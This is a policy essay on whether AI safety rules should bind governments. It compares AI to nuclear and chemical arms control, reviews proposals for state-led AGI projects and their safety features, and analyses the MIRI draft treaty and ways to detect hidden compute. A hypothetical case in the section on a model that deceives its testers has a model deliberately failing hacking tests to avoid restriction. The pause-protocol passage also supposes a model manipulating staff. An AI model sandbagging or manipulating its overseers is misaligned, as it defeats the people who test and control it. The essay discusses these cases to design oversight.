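The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, exempts some governments from controls they impose on others. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep such weapons. All other members promise not to acquire any and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts their civilian nuclear material to weapons.

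The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but it does not require inspections of their weapons plants. Each has volunteered some civilian sites for inspection. The American offer excludes activities "with direct national security significance".

Other members have a narrower exemption. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, a state can withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use that the treaty doesn't ban, which in practice means fuel for submarines. It must declare the withdrawal, promise that the material won't go into weapons and agree on when inspections resume. The IAEA has no right to approve the military project or see classified information about it. The exemption is risky because some naval reactors run on uranium enriched enough for a bomb. Australia and Brazil, which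 both want nuclear-powered submarines, have been negotiating arrangements with the IAEA, and whatever they agree will set a precedent.

Inspection caught some violations and missed others. Iraq hid a weapons programme from the IAEA until after the 1991 Gulf War, partly at sites inspectors were already visiting. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's declaration did not match its plutonium samples. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Still, only nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many officials expected in the 1960s. An unequal rule can work if enough of the states it binds think they are safer with it, though the five states the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons have little reason to accept tighter rules.

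### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same rules to every member. None may develop, make, keep or use chemical weapons. Each had to declare its stockpiles and production plants, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sent inspectors into military depots to watch the destruction. The exceptions depend on what the chemicals are used for. Armies may keep small amounts of toxic agents to test gas masks, for example, and police may use tear gas, which soldiers may not use as a method of warfare.

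If one member of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspects another of violating it, it can demand a challenge inspection of any site. The suspected government may cover sensitive equipment and remove secret papers, but it may not refuse the inspection. No member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years. The convention has no national-security exemption from these inspections, but Congress added one to the US law that implements it, which lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security.

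Eight members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) declared chemical weapons stockpiles totalling 72,304 tonnes, and OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of all of it. Russia finished in 2017, and the United States destroyed its last munition on 7 July 2023, more than eleven years after the final deadline.

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could count the weapons that governments declared, but they had much less chance of finding hidden ones. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up its declared weapons, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. In March 2018, just over five months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with a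 Soviet-designed nerve agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

A ban is less effective without inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also binds armies but has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it while running a huge secret programme. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

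The chemical weapons rules are an encouraging precedent for anyone who wants AI rules to bind armies, but governments agreed to them after coming to see chemical weapons as less useful than other arms. The five nuclear powers did not see nuclear weapons that way in 1968, and governments do not see AI that way now.

### How far the comparison reaches AI

The secrecy argument applies well to AI. DOE told Judge Taylor that ordinary regulation would expose weapons data, and a defence ministry can make the same claim about a model's abilities. The nuclear and chemical cases offer practical solutions, such as inspectors with security clearances and rules for covering equipment. The Board's experience in 2026 is a warning that clearances are of little use if the agency controls inspectors' access.

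Security agencies adopting AI also face time pressure like DOE's. DOE was trying to produce more weapons when it restricted the Board's access, and security agencies are under orders to adopt frontier models without delay. In both cases, the managers who must meet the target also judge whether the work is safe. An AI laboratory could move much faster than a plutonium factory, so a yearly report to Congress might describe a model that the laboratory has already replaced.

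The comparison is weakest on detection. Plutonium stays in soil for thousands of years, and outsiders can measure it without anyone's permission. After a fire at Rocky Flats in 1969, independent scientists found plutonium in the ground beyond the fence. An AI model with a hidden objective leaves no such trace outside the building, and even an inspector with full access might miss the flaw. A laboratory can also delete a model, or copy it to another network, much faster than it can clean out a contaminated building.

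Inspectors can test an exact copy of an AI model without stopping anyone's work, whereas nobody could run a duplicate of the Rocky Flats plant to test its fire risk. An outside inspector could also learn what a model did from complete logs, if the laboratory kept them and allowed access.

Congress and the courts narrowed the nuclear exemption largely in response to visible harm, such as mercury in the creeks at Oak Ridge. If an exempt laboratory's AI model has a hidden flaw, lawmakers may see no comparable evidence until the model has caused serious damage.

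## Proposals for state-led AGI projects

People who want a government to build AGI often cite the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that made the first atomic bombs. In a state-led AGI project, a government would direct the work, even if private companies employed the researchers. Laws written for companies might then not cover the country's most capable model, in which case its safety would depend on whatever rules the project set for itself.

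### The main proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known proposal for a state-led AGI project in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, he predicts that the US government will have an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 because officials won't leave a technology of such military importance to a start-up. The leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks), a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions on chips and power. The companies might work under contract, as Boeing does for the Pentagon.

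Aschenbrenner doubts that regulation could keep up, because he expects AI to advance so fast that officials would be making wartime decisions on ambiguous evidence, with no time to write safety standards. To restrain the state-led project, he relies on the existing American system of courts, checks and balances, and generals who refuse illegal orders. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, but he proposes no outside tests or rule for when to stop. He admits that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks would operate.

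Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, read Aschenbrenner as wanting the government to ban private companies from such work. His chapter is milder, since he expects companies to develop civilian uses once the initial danger has passed. His political forecasts had not come true by May 2026. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the AI labs had not merged and Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, though some of his deadlines run to 2028.

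In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites this as a sign that the government may want more control over AI development. The commission also recommended giving AI and cloud companies long-term contracts and giving their supplies the Pentagon's highest priority rating. It attached no conditions on testing or oversight.

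The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, uses the name "Plan B" for a strategy in which the US government takes charge without a strong international agreement. According to Marsh's guest post on the group's blog, *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, the United States would build a lead of at least a year, develop the most capable AI it could still control, and then use up the lead on alignment research done largely by AI. It would cooperate with willing developers and sabotage the others, including Chinese ones. Plan B doesn't specify who would own the laboratories, so it could involve one merged project or several companies under close government direction.

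Marsh considers Plan B much worse than Plan A, an agreement with China to slow down, but better than leaving companies to race with little government involvement. One danger of Plan B is that leaders could more easily claim that they needed exclusive access to the models and that transparency would slow the country down. For oversight, Marsh mainly proposes a joint congressional committee on AGI that could issue subpoenas and handle classified information. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario from 2026, recommends Plan A.

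In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more private companies build AGI under government rules and sell shares to people and governments around the world. The host government could halt work on more advanced models until a company met safety standards, but it would promise not to nationalise the company. Bostrom points out that a nationalised American project would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's population from ownership. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, he puts such a project at about 0.96, against perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership. This advantage in equality is modest, and founders' shares with extra votes, which Bostrom allows, could erase it.

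Bostrom's model has a clearer advantage on exemptions because it keeps the developer and the regulator separate, so a licensing law or a pause would apply to whoever was building AGI. But the model does less to restrain the government as a customer. Bostrom expects the government to want full access to the best AI models, and notes that it could legally force companies to fill its orders first.

Several governments could also run a project together. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if the first AGI project might turn into a kind of world government, a coalition of democracies should lead it under temporary rules that give each country a fixed share of the votes. A president could not rewrite those rules alone as long as the other members controlled something the project needed, such as chip factories.

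### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is the closest thing the United States has to a national AI project. The Department of Energy leads it and aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The department's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes the project as a scientific platform.

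By late 2026 the Genesis Mission did not amount to a state-led AGI project. It spreads its money widely, with 297 projects in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) puts an October round of awards at $159 million. The mission also depends on private companies, which *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports have committed $2.5 billion in computing power, access to their models and other help.

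Congress has been cautious about funding. Both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, though other federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion. In November, Senate appropriators proposed capping funding for Genesis work across three of the department's offices at about $467.8 million, Wilkinson reports. That would be a tiny fraction of what Aschenbrenner expects an AGI project to cost.

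NSPM-11 also points towards partnership with AI companies, as DiMolfetta reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Still, the Genesis Mission could be the start of a state project, because the Energy Department's laboratories have supercomputers, secure sites and staff with security clearances. If one of these laboratories began training frontier models, it could avoid most of the proposed controls on private developers.

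### Ways around a licence or a pause

Congress could free a state project from a licensing law or a pause most directly by writing an exemption for national defence into the law.

The president might get a similar result without a new law by using the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act allows the president to make companies accept defence contracts and fill them before other orders, and to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the government could use these powers to monopolise computing power, which would in effect ban private companies from training frontier models.

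Suppose a licensing law lets any approved company train a frontier model, and three cloud companies own most of the suitable chips. The president gives a state AGI project top priority, and the project orders nearly all of the three companies' capacity for two years. Without nationalising any company, the government has left private developers with licences but few chips to train on.

Under the Defense Production Act, the president may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress, and in 1953 Congress let the act's original power to requisition property lapse. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that a literal reading of the act allows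 the government to absorb computing power, but says that lawyers dispute whether this would work without the approval of Congress or the courts.

Presidents have so far used the act more cautiously on AI. The Biden administration used it to make developers report safety test results, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024). In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use it to force Anthropic to supply Claude. But the act's scope depends on what counts as national defence, and Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that administrations of both parties have kept widening the definition. Marsh discusses a law that would explicitly let the government consolidate computing power, but worries that it would make a race with China more attractive.

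Classification can hide a project from a licensing office even if the law contains no exemption. The Pentagon already runs "special access programmes", which are kept more secret than ordinary classified work. For the most sensitive of them, the defence secretary can limit reports to a few senior members of Congress. Outsiders might notice a large data centre's electricity use, but that would not reveal which model was running there.

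Congress could ban private companies from training frontier models and let the state continue. This would create a government monopoly, although supporters might call it a pause. Aschenbrenner compares AGI with nuclear weapons, for which private companies make parts but may not possess a finished bomb. The comparison understates the drawbacks of a ban, because companies would have many civilian uses for AGI and have none for a warhead.

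An exemption or a ban would at least require a public vote. But the president could invoke the Defense Production Act by order, and the public might not learn of a classified project until years later.

### The case for a single project

The best argument for centralising is security. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, has the model. Aschenbrenner thinks private laboratories could not stop a determined Chinese effort to steal them, and that only a government can provide the necessary vetting, monitoring and physical protection. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study that also found that companies might be unable to stop well-resourced states without government help. But *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a government project built from existing supply chains could install Chinese sabotage devices in its own data centres.

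A government can also protect a laboratory without running it. In a 2025 Washington Examiner op-ed, *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*, the economist Sebastien Laye proposes a partnership like the one that sped up the development of COVID-19 vaccines. He describes a workshop of six professional forecasters and five policy experts. They doubted that officials could manage AI research directly, because most of the leading researchers work for private companies, but they saw a clear need for government help with security. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* similarly points out that the Pentagon keeps the most important secrets of its submarines and bombers even though much of the supply chain is private and open.

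A single project would also end the race between American developers. Competition can weaken companies' safety policies, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer got ahead. A single project could set one threshold for stopping, with no domestic rival to undercut it. Having fewer projects also lowers the chance that one will be reckless, though safety would then depend on the caution of the one that remains.

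Supporters of a state-led project hope that pooling computing power would increase the American lead over China and leave time to slow down later. According to *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a 2024 research note by Forethought, a country with a bigger lead has less reason to race. A government two years ahead of its rival could stop to investigate a strange test result, which would be hard to do with a lead of only a month.

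### The case against

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* gives several reasons why centralising might make the race worse. A single project could be less innovative than several competing ones, so it might not increase the lead over China at all. If the government had created the project to beat China, its leaders might find it politically harder to pause, even with a comfortable lead. China might also respond by trying harder to steal the weights or by blockading Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made.

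Critics also think that talk of a Manhattan Project for AI helps create the danger the project is supposed to meet. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a contest for national survival makes such a contest more likely. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several scientists on the original Manhattan Project later concluded that exaggerated reports of German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious.

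Replacing several competing companies with a single classified project would remove most of the scrutiny that AI developers face. When there are several companies, rivals test one another's products, customers find faults, and researchers who dislike one laboratory's methods can move to another. If the single project's way of controlling AI had a hidden flaw, every model it built might share that flaw. A spy would also need to get into only one organisation.

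Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising AGI development would be bad, because it would concentrate power and could help someone seize control of the state. But it describes the overall balance as very unclear, and would rather improve whichever arrangement comes about than campaign for or against a single project.

Marsh is more worried about companies, and thinks that if the government leaves them to race, at least one is extremely likely to rush towards superintelligence that nobody can control. The disagreement is partly about whether careless developers or powerful officials are the greater danger, but the two positions are compatible up to a point. A government could protect several laboratories from theft and hold them all to the same limits without merging them. That would provide most of the security benefits of centralising and keep the regulator separate from the developers.

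The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* rejects both government ownership and central management of AI. The journalist Spencer Ackerman argued the opposite in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026). He considers AI a weapon of mass destruction that society cannot leave to oligarchs.

### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a government-led AGI project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the government should centralise AGI development. The report proposes seven safety features based on expert interviews. They offer much more protection against an accident than against a president or general determined to go ahead.

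The report calls its system for passing on warnings "information escalation". Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, each time they scaled up a model by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on a list of dangerous ones. Urgent warnings could reach the president through something like CRITIC, an intelligence alert system dating from 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

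Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel for staff who think a decision is unsafe, modelled on the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. There, a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews technical objections. A surrogate could present the case to keep the dissenter anonymous, and the dissenter could appeal. The panel would have to try to resolve the dispute, whereas some agencies' dissent channels only inform the leadership.

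Dissenters would still need protection from their superiors. The law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger", but such a danger is hard to prove for AI risks on which experts disagree. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Congress could make that change, though the general protections for contractors exclude work for intelligence agencies, which have separate rules. A superior could also take away a dissenter's security clearance, and courts have rarely questioned such decisions since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988).

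The pause protocols would let even junior technical staff halt a training run immediately. To do so, a staff member would contact a designated colleague, whom the project would keep away from the model in case the model had learned to manipulate people. The staff member might have to justify the halt to the compliance and risk teams within an hour. A longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, and an oversight board would make the final decision. Toyota similarly lets any worker on its factory lines stop production by pulling a cord.

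The project would also have to stop at planned checkpoints, such as before and after a model's initial training, before staff used the model internally, and before it gained access to more systems. At each checkpoint, the technical team would give the board a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that continuing was safe. The board could approve it only by a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write an adequate safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause.

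The president could also order a halt, which creates no conflict if the staff are already worried. But if the staff want to stop and the president wants to continue, an engineer can halt a run and a manager can assign someone else to restart it. The protocol therefore works only if the board's decision binds the managers and the president.

Congress would create the board by statute and fill it with civilian technical experts. The board would judge technical safety and leave strategy to others. It could refuse to let the project train a model at a new scale or use a finished model for certain kinds of research. That power would make it stronger than the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which can only recommend changes at nuclear weapons plants. Hastings-Woodhouse likens its powers more to those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose rules are binding.

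A president could not abolish such a board by memorandum, but could leave its seats empty, as recent administrations have done at the nuclear weapons board. A president could also dismiss its members, as Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in June 2025, and courts may not uphold a law that forbids this. If the project ignored the board's refusal, somebody would have to take it to court, and few people who knew about the refusal would be free to discuss it. Congress could withhold money from unapproved training runs if it knew about them.

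Two internal teams would check the project's work. An audit team, perhaps under a special inspector general, would look for failures in the project's safety methods. The other would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. An inspector general can demand documents and report to Congress but cannot stop a training run. The defence secretary can block the Pentagon inspector general's audits of sensitive operational or intelligence matters, although the inspector must then inform Congress. The risk estimates would not be binding, so a general could continue the project despite a high estimate.

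A geopolitics division would track rival countries' progress and prepare for crises. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to separate it from the people building AGI, who might exaggerate a foreign threat to justify moving faster. One suggestion is to put the division in the Defense Department, but the secretary could still press it for a convenient answer. The division would also plan how to stop a coup by people within the project, through an emergency shutdown or military intervention. That plan would help little if the president or the military commanders were leading the coup.

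A verification project, probably at an Energy Department laboratory, would develop ways to check whether countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI. It might design chips that block forbidden computations. The work would make it easier for a president who wanted an agreement to sign one, but it could not be used to force a president to negotiate.

The last feature is a plan for research done by AI, under which the board would limit how much authority AI systems could have and how far they could speed up the project. If AI made research thirty times faster, human supervisors might need at least thirty times as many hours to review it. These limits would depend on the board's authority and would be among the hardest to defend against a president who believed China had none.

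### A model that deceives its testers

Suppose a tester finds that a model in training has been deliberately failing hacking tests, apparently to keep its developers from restricting it. The table compares what might happen in a classified government project, in the same project with Hastings-Woodhouse's safety features, and in a private company under a state disclosure law.

| Time since the test | Classified project | Project with the safety features | Company |
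|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | The tester tells a manager, who decides whether to stop the run | The tester has the run halted | The tester tells a manager, who decides whether to stop the run |
| First day | The project's leaders choose which cleared officials to tell | The board and a senior official receive a report | Executives and lawyers decide whether they must report the incident |
| First two weeks | The leaders need not tell any outsider | The board votes on whether to resume | State officials receive a report if the law counts the deception as an incident |
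| Later | A few members of Congress may hear of it in a secret briefing | The inspector general can report to Congress | Staff may have legal protection if they warn the authorities |

The company has an advantage over the ordinary classified project because someone outside the company may find out about the deception. But state officials could not stop the run, and the law might not even require a report if the deception had injured nobody. The federal government might intervene, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026, but no comparable outside authority oversees the government's own project.

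The safety features would make the government project easier to stop than the company's, because the tester could stop the run and the board could refuse to restart it. But if an intelligence report said that China was close to AGI, the president could order the run to resume against the board's wishes. The president might dismiss the board's members, or claim that the run is a matter of strategy and therefore outside their authority. The engineers could refuse to continue, but unless the law gave them a protected way to tell Congress, the president could replace them without anyone outside the project knowing.

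## Pause and treaty proposals: whether states bind themselves

Domestic law might not stop a president from continuing a state-led AGI project over its engineers' objections. An international agreement might, if it covered government projects as well as private ones. The main proposals for a pause differ on whether to cover government projects.

### Two appeals from March 2023

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted no exemption for the state. His 2023 article in Time magazine, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, calls for shutting down all large AI training runs, with a ceiling on computing power that falls as training methods improve. He wrote: "No exceptions for anyone, including governments and militaries." He could imagine one exception, based on what an AI was trained on rather than who trained it. It would have covered AI trained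 solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, and he would have dropped it if it complicated matters.

Yudkowsky expects that anyone who builds superhuman AI with present methods will lose control of it. If he is right, a disciplined military laboratory would lose control just as a start-up would, so exempting it from a ban would protect nobody. He was also willing to see governments bomb a data centre that broke such a ban.

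The article responded to a much milder open letter from the same month. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the companies refused, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium", according to Fortune (2023). The letter gave governments the role of enforcer. This hardly mattered in 2023, because the laboratories able to build such systems were private, but a legislator turning the letter into law would have had to decide whether it applied to the army. The signatories also wanted the pause to be "verifiable" but did not explain how to verify it.

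Later that year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) put a worldwide moratorium into treaty form, borrowing principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. MIRI's 2025 draft is far more detailed.

### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fifteen-article agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The aim is to halt, possibly for decades, work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

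The ban binds governments directly, since each member promises not to conduct training runs above the limits or let anyone else in its jurisdiction do so. A defence ministry could not avoid the ban by claiming a harmless purpose, because the draft presumes that any unauthorised development above the limits aims at superintelligence. This rules out a purpose-based exclusion like the one in the EU AI Act.

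The draft measures training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use:

- Above 10^24 operations, training a new model is forbidden. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as much for its V3 model.
- For further training of models that predate the agreement, the ceiling is 10^23.
- Permitted runs above 10^22 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either country's inspectors may refuse.
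- Runs below 10^22 need no approval.

Approval would be awkward for a security agency because the coalition's technical staff must be able to see all the training code and data, under supervision and with their access logged. An agency that wanted to train a modest model on intercepted messages would have to let foreigners see the messages or give up the training run.

The draft also requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip for AI, to sit in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Within 120 days, each government must submit a register of its clusters, with locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors have certified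 its destruction.

Armed forces and intelligence agencies get one concession, in Article VII. The technical body would adapt its checks to a site's sensitivity, so a secret facility might have more automated monitoring and let foreign inspectors into less of the building. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that military and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, and that different rules for different sites could make the agreement look unfair. Their compromise is still much narrower than the exemptions in the AI Act or the Council of Europe treaty, because it relaxes only the method of checking and keeps the prohibition on training.

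### What Washington and Beijing could block

The United States and China would have a larger advantage than any Article VII provides, because they are the only initial members of the Executive Council, which governs the agreement and decides by consensus. If China suspected a secret cluster in Nevada and asked for a challenge inspection, the council would have to agree, so the United States could block it by voting no. The draft does not require a government to abstain when its own site is in question. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

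Once the council approved an inspection, the host country would have 24 hours to grant access. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search departing vehicles. But the host would have to approve the inspection team, and no country would need to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

Washington and Beijing could also loosen the rules together. The technical body may authorise exceptions for activities its director considers safe, such as medical technology, and the council appoints the director. Amendments need only the council's consent. Other members may make recommendations but have no vote, so the two governments could permit military work that everyone else had renounced.

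Scher and colleagues justify this arrangement by pointing to the power the two countries already have over AI. They also don't expect either country to rely on the council. Each would run its own verification effort through its intelligence services, and the technical body would have to pass on what it learned unfiltered. The veto therefore matters less if one side can find out by other means what the other is doing.

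### Refusal and withdrawal

If a member broke the rules, the council could demand extra monitoring, require it to surrender hardware, or call for sanctions. Failing that, any member with credible evidence of a forbidden project could take what the draft calls "protective actions", including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. Except in emergencies, these would be a last resort. The attacking government would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and the other members would agree not to treat a proportionate action as aggression.

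A small country would probably take such threats seriously. They are much less credible between the two governments that matter most, the United States and China, because bombing a data centre in either country would mean attacking a nuclear power.

A government may leave the draft treaty on 12 months' notice if it decides its supreme interests are at risk. Before leaving, it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and other countries may still act against it afterwards. The authors accept that such penalties can fail, as they did when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also mention, but leave out of the draft, the option of the United States and China installing switches that could permanently shut off each other's clusters. The Pentagon would be hard to persuade, because under NSPM-11 American security agencies must not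 let even a domestic supplier disable an AI system they depend on without the government's approval.

### *A Narrow Path* and its shared laboratory

*A Narrow Path* is a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. In the first phase, national regulators would license large models and could shut down projects. The second phase would create international institutions to stop rivalry between countries or "rogue development by state and non-state actors" from making the system collapse. The plan therefore treats states as possible violators as well as enforcers.

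In the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti, who runs ControlAI, said the plan's 20-year period was partly a way to test it, because the planners had to ask whether each measure would hold that long. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that a later plan from the AI Futures Project would delay superintelligence until 2040. A long pause is harder to enforce against states, because a secret programme has years to improve its methods.

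The regulators in the first phase are supposed to be independent of politics. This is difficult to arrange in China, where regulators answer to the party, and it can't be taken for granted in the United States, where presidents have dismissed nuclear and privacy regulators. A regulator that depends on the government can still police companies, but it is poorly placed to shut down the government's own laboratory.

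*A Narrow Path* proposes international institutions, including GUARD, a joint research project. One reader described the plan's core idea as a variant of a Manhattan Project for AI, with more attention to international stability and a ban on competitors. Miotti had earlier co-written a proposal for a similar body, the Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be allowed to do advanced work that a moratorium would forbid for everyone else.

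An exemption for a shared laboratory is still an entity-based exclusion, though it covers several governments. Compared with a national exemption, it would give members less reason to race and let each see what the others were doing. But if nobody knows how to control a model above the limit, the laboratory's international staff won't know either. If people do know, each government will ask why it may not train one at home.

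### Finding computers that a state wants to hide

All these plans depend on detecting a government that cheats. Scher and colleagues discuss eleven methods for locating chips and give their own estimates of how useful each is for clusters of different sizes.

Sales records are a good start, because even a classified programme has probably bought chips through a supplier that kept accounts. But they miss smuggled chips, and by one estimate China has between 100,000 and a million smuggled H100s. They would also be less reliable if a government controlled its own chip factories and their books.

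Electricity use is harder to falsify. An H100 draws 700 watts, so a cluster of 10,000 needs seven megawatts for the chips alone, plus cooling. Satellites can detect the transmission lines, substations and waste heat of large sites. Their images don't show whether the power is feeding chips or an aluminium smelter, so Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting smelters too. An inspector who gets inside will recognise a data centre at once but won't be able to tell what it is computing.

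Whistleblowers can report on activity that satellites and sales records miss. The authors rate them very useful for international checks at every cluster size, since a secret project needs technicians, suppliers and researchers. The draft would forbid prosecuting or dismissing them and require members to offer them asylum. This would be a large change in the law for an engineer at a weapons laboratory, because telling a foreign inspector about a classified programme is now a serious crime. A government could also choose staff for their loyalty and hide the project's purpose from most of them.

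On the draft's assumptions, an H100 in a training run does about 10^15 useful operations a second, so a hidden cluster of a thousand H100s would reach the forbidden 10^24 operations in a little under twelve days. The table extends the calculation to 10^26 operations, the size at which the FRONTIER Act would start to treat a model as a frontier model.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations | Power for the chips | Prospect of finding it |
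|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 70 MW | Hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | 7 MW | Intelligence services can probably find it |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | 0.7 MW | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | 70 kW | Difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | 11 kW | Very difficult |

A government could therefore break the draft's limit with a hundred chips in an ordinary building, probably without being noticed. Training a model at the 10^26 scale within a few months would take about 10,000 chips, close to the number that foreign intelligence services could be expected to find. At the start of a pause, the most important violations are therefore also the easiest to detect.

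This advantage would not last if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years it would have fallen 27-fold, so about 370 chips could do the work of the original 10,000. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training and better chips. It bans research into spreading a training run across many sites too, because otherwise a government could divide a thousand chips among 63 rooms, each too small to register.

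Research is even harder to police than chips because a handful of people with ordinary computers can work on a new training method. The draft would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers, but it would also let the home state supervise the interviews. A scientist is unlikely to describe a secret military project in front of officials from their own government.

Declared military data centres pose a different problem, because their locations are known but foreigners are not allowed to see the work done there. Inspectors could still limit what the chips can do by requiring slow cables between them. Training requires fast connections, whereas running a finished model needs much less bandwidth, so slow cables would make large training runs impractical. Inspectors could check the cables and measure power use without seeing any intelligence data.

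The cables would do nothing about a dangerous model that already existed. In August 2025 the draft said that existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence substantially just by running. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, so that judgement may be out of date. If a classified data centre can do forbidden research by running a finished model, inspectors would need to know what the model is working on, and the agency wants to keep that secret from them.

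### Why governments might not sign

If the United States and China halted frontier AI development at their companies but exempted defence, thousands of researchers would be out of work, and military programmes would be the only place they could legally continue it. Those programmes could also take over the companies' idle chips. Neither government could tell whether the other's programme was a small precaution or a full attempt at superintelligence, so both would have reason to hurry. Frontier development would continue, and fewer outsiders would be able to see it than before the pause.

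If the agreement included defence, each government would have to admit a rival's inspectors to some of its most secret sites, in return for assurances it could not fully check. The United States would also give up its lead, as Scher and colleagues concede. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A government that trusted its own engineers more than its rival's promises would probably refuse to sign.

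One reply is that governments have misjudged their interests. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that no state benefits if anyone builds an uncontrollable technology that would strip every state of its sovereignty. Its author wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home first and then recruit other countries. The argument is sound if superintelligence really is uncontrollable. But an official who believes that the country's own laboratory could control it will see the ban as a request to give up a decisive weapon. A treaty therefore depends heavily on how seriously leaders take the danger. As of mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, neither the United States nor China was concerned enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

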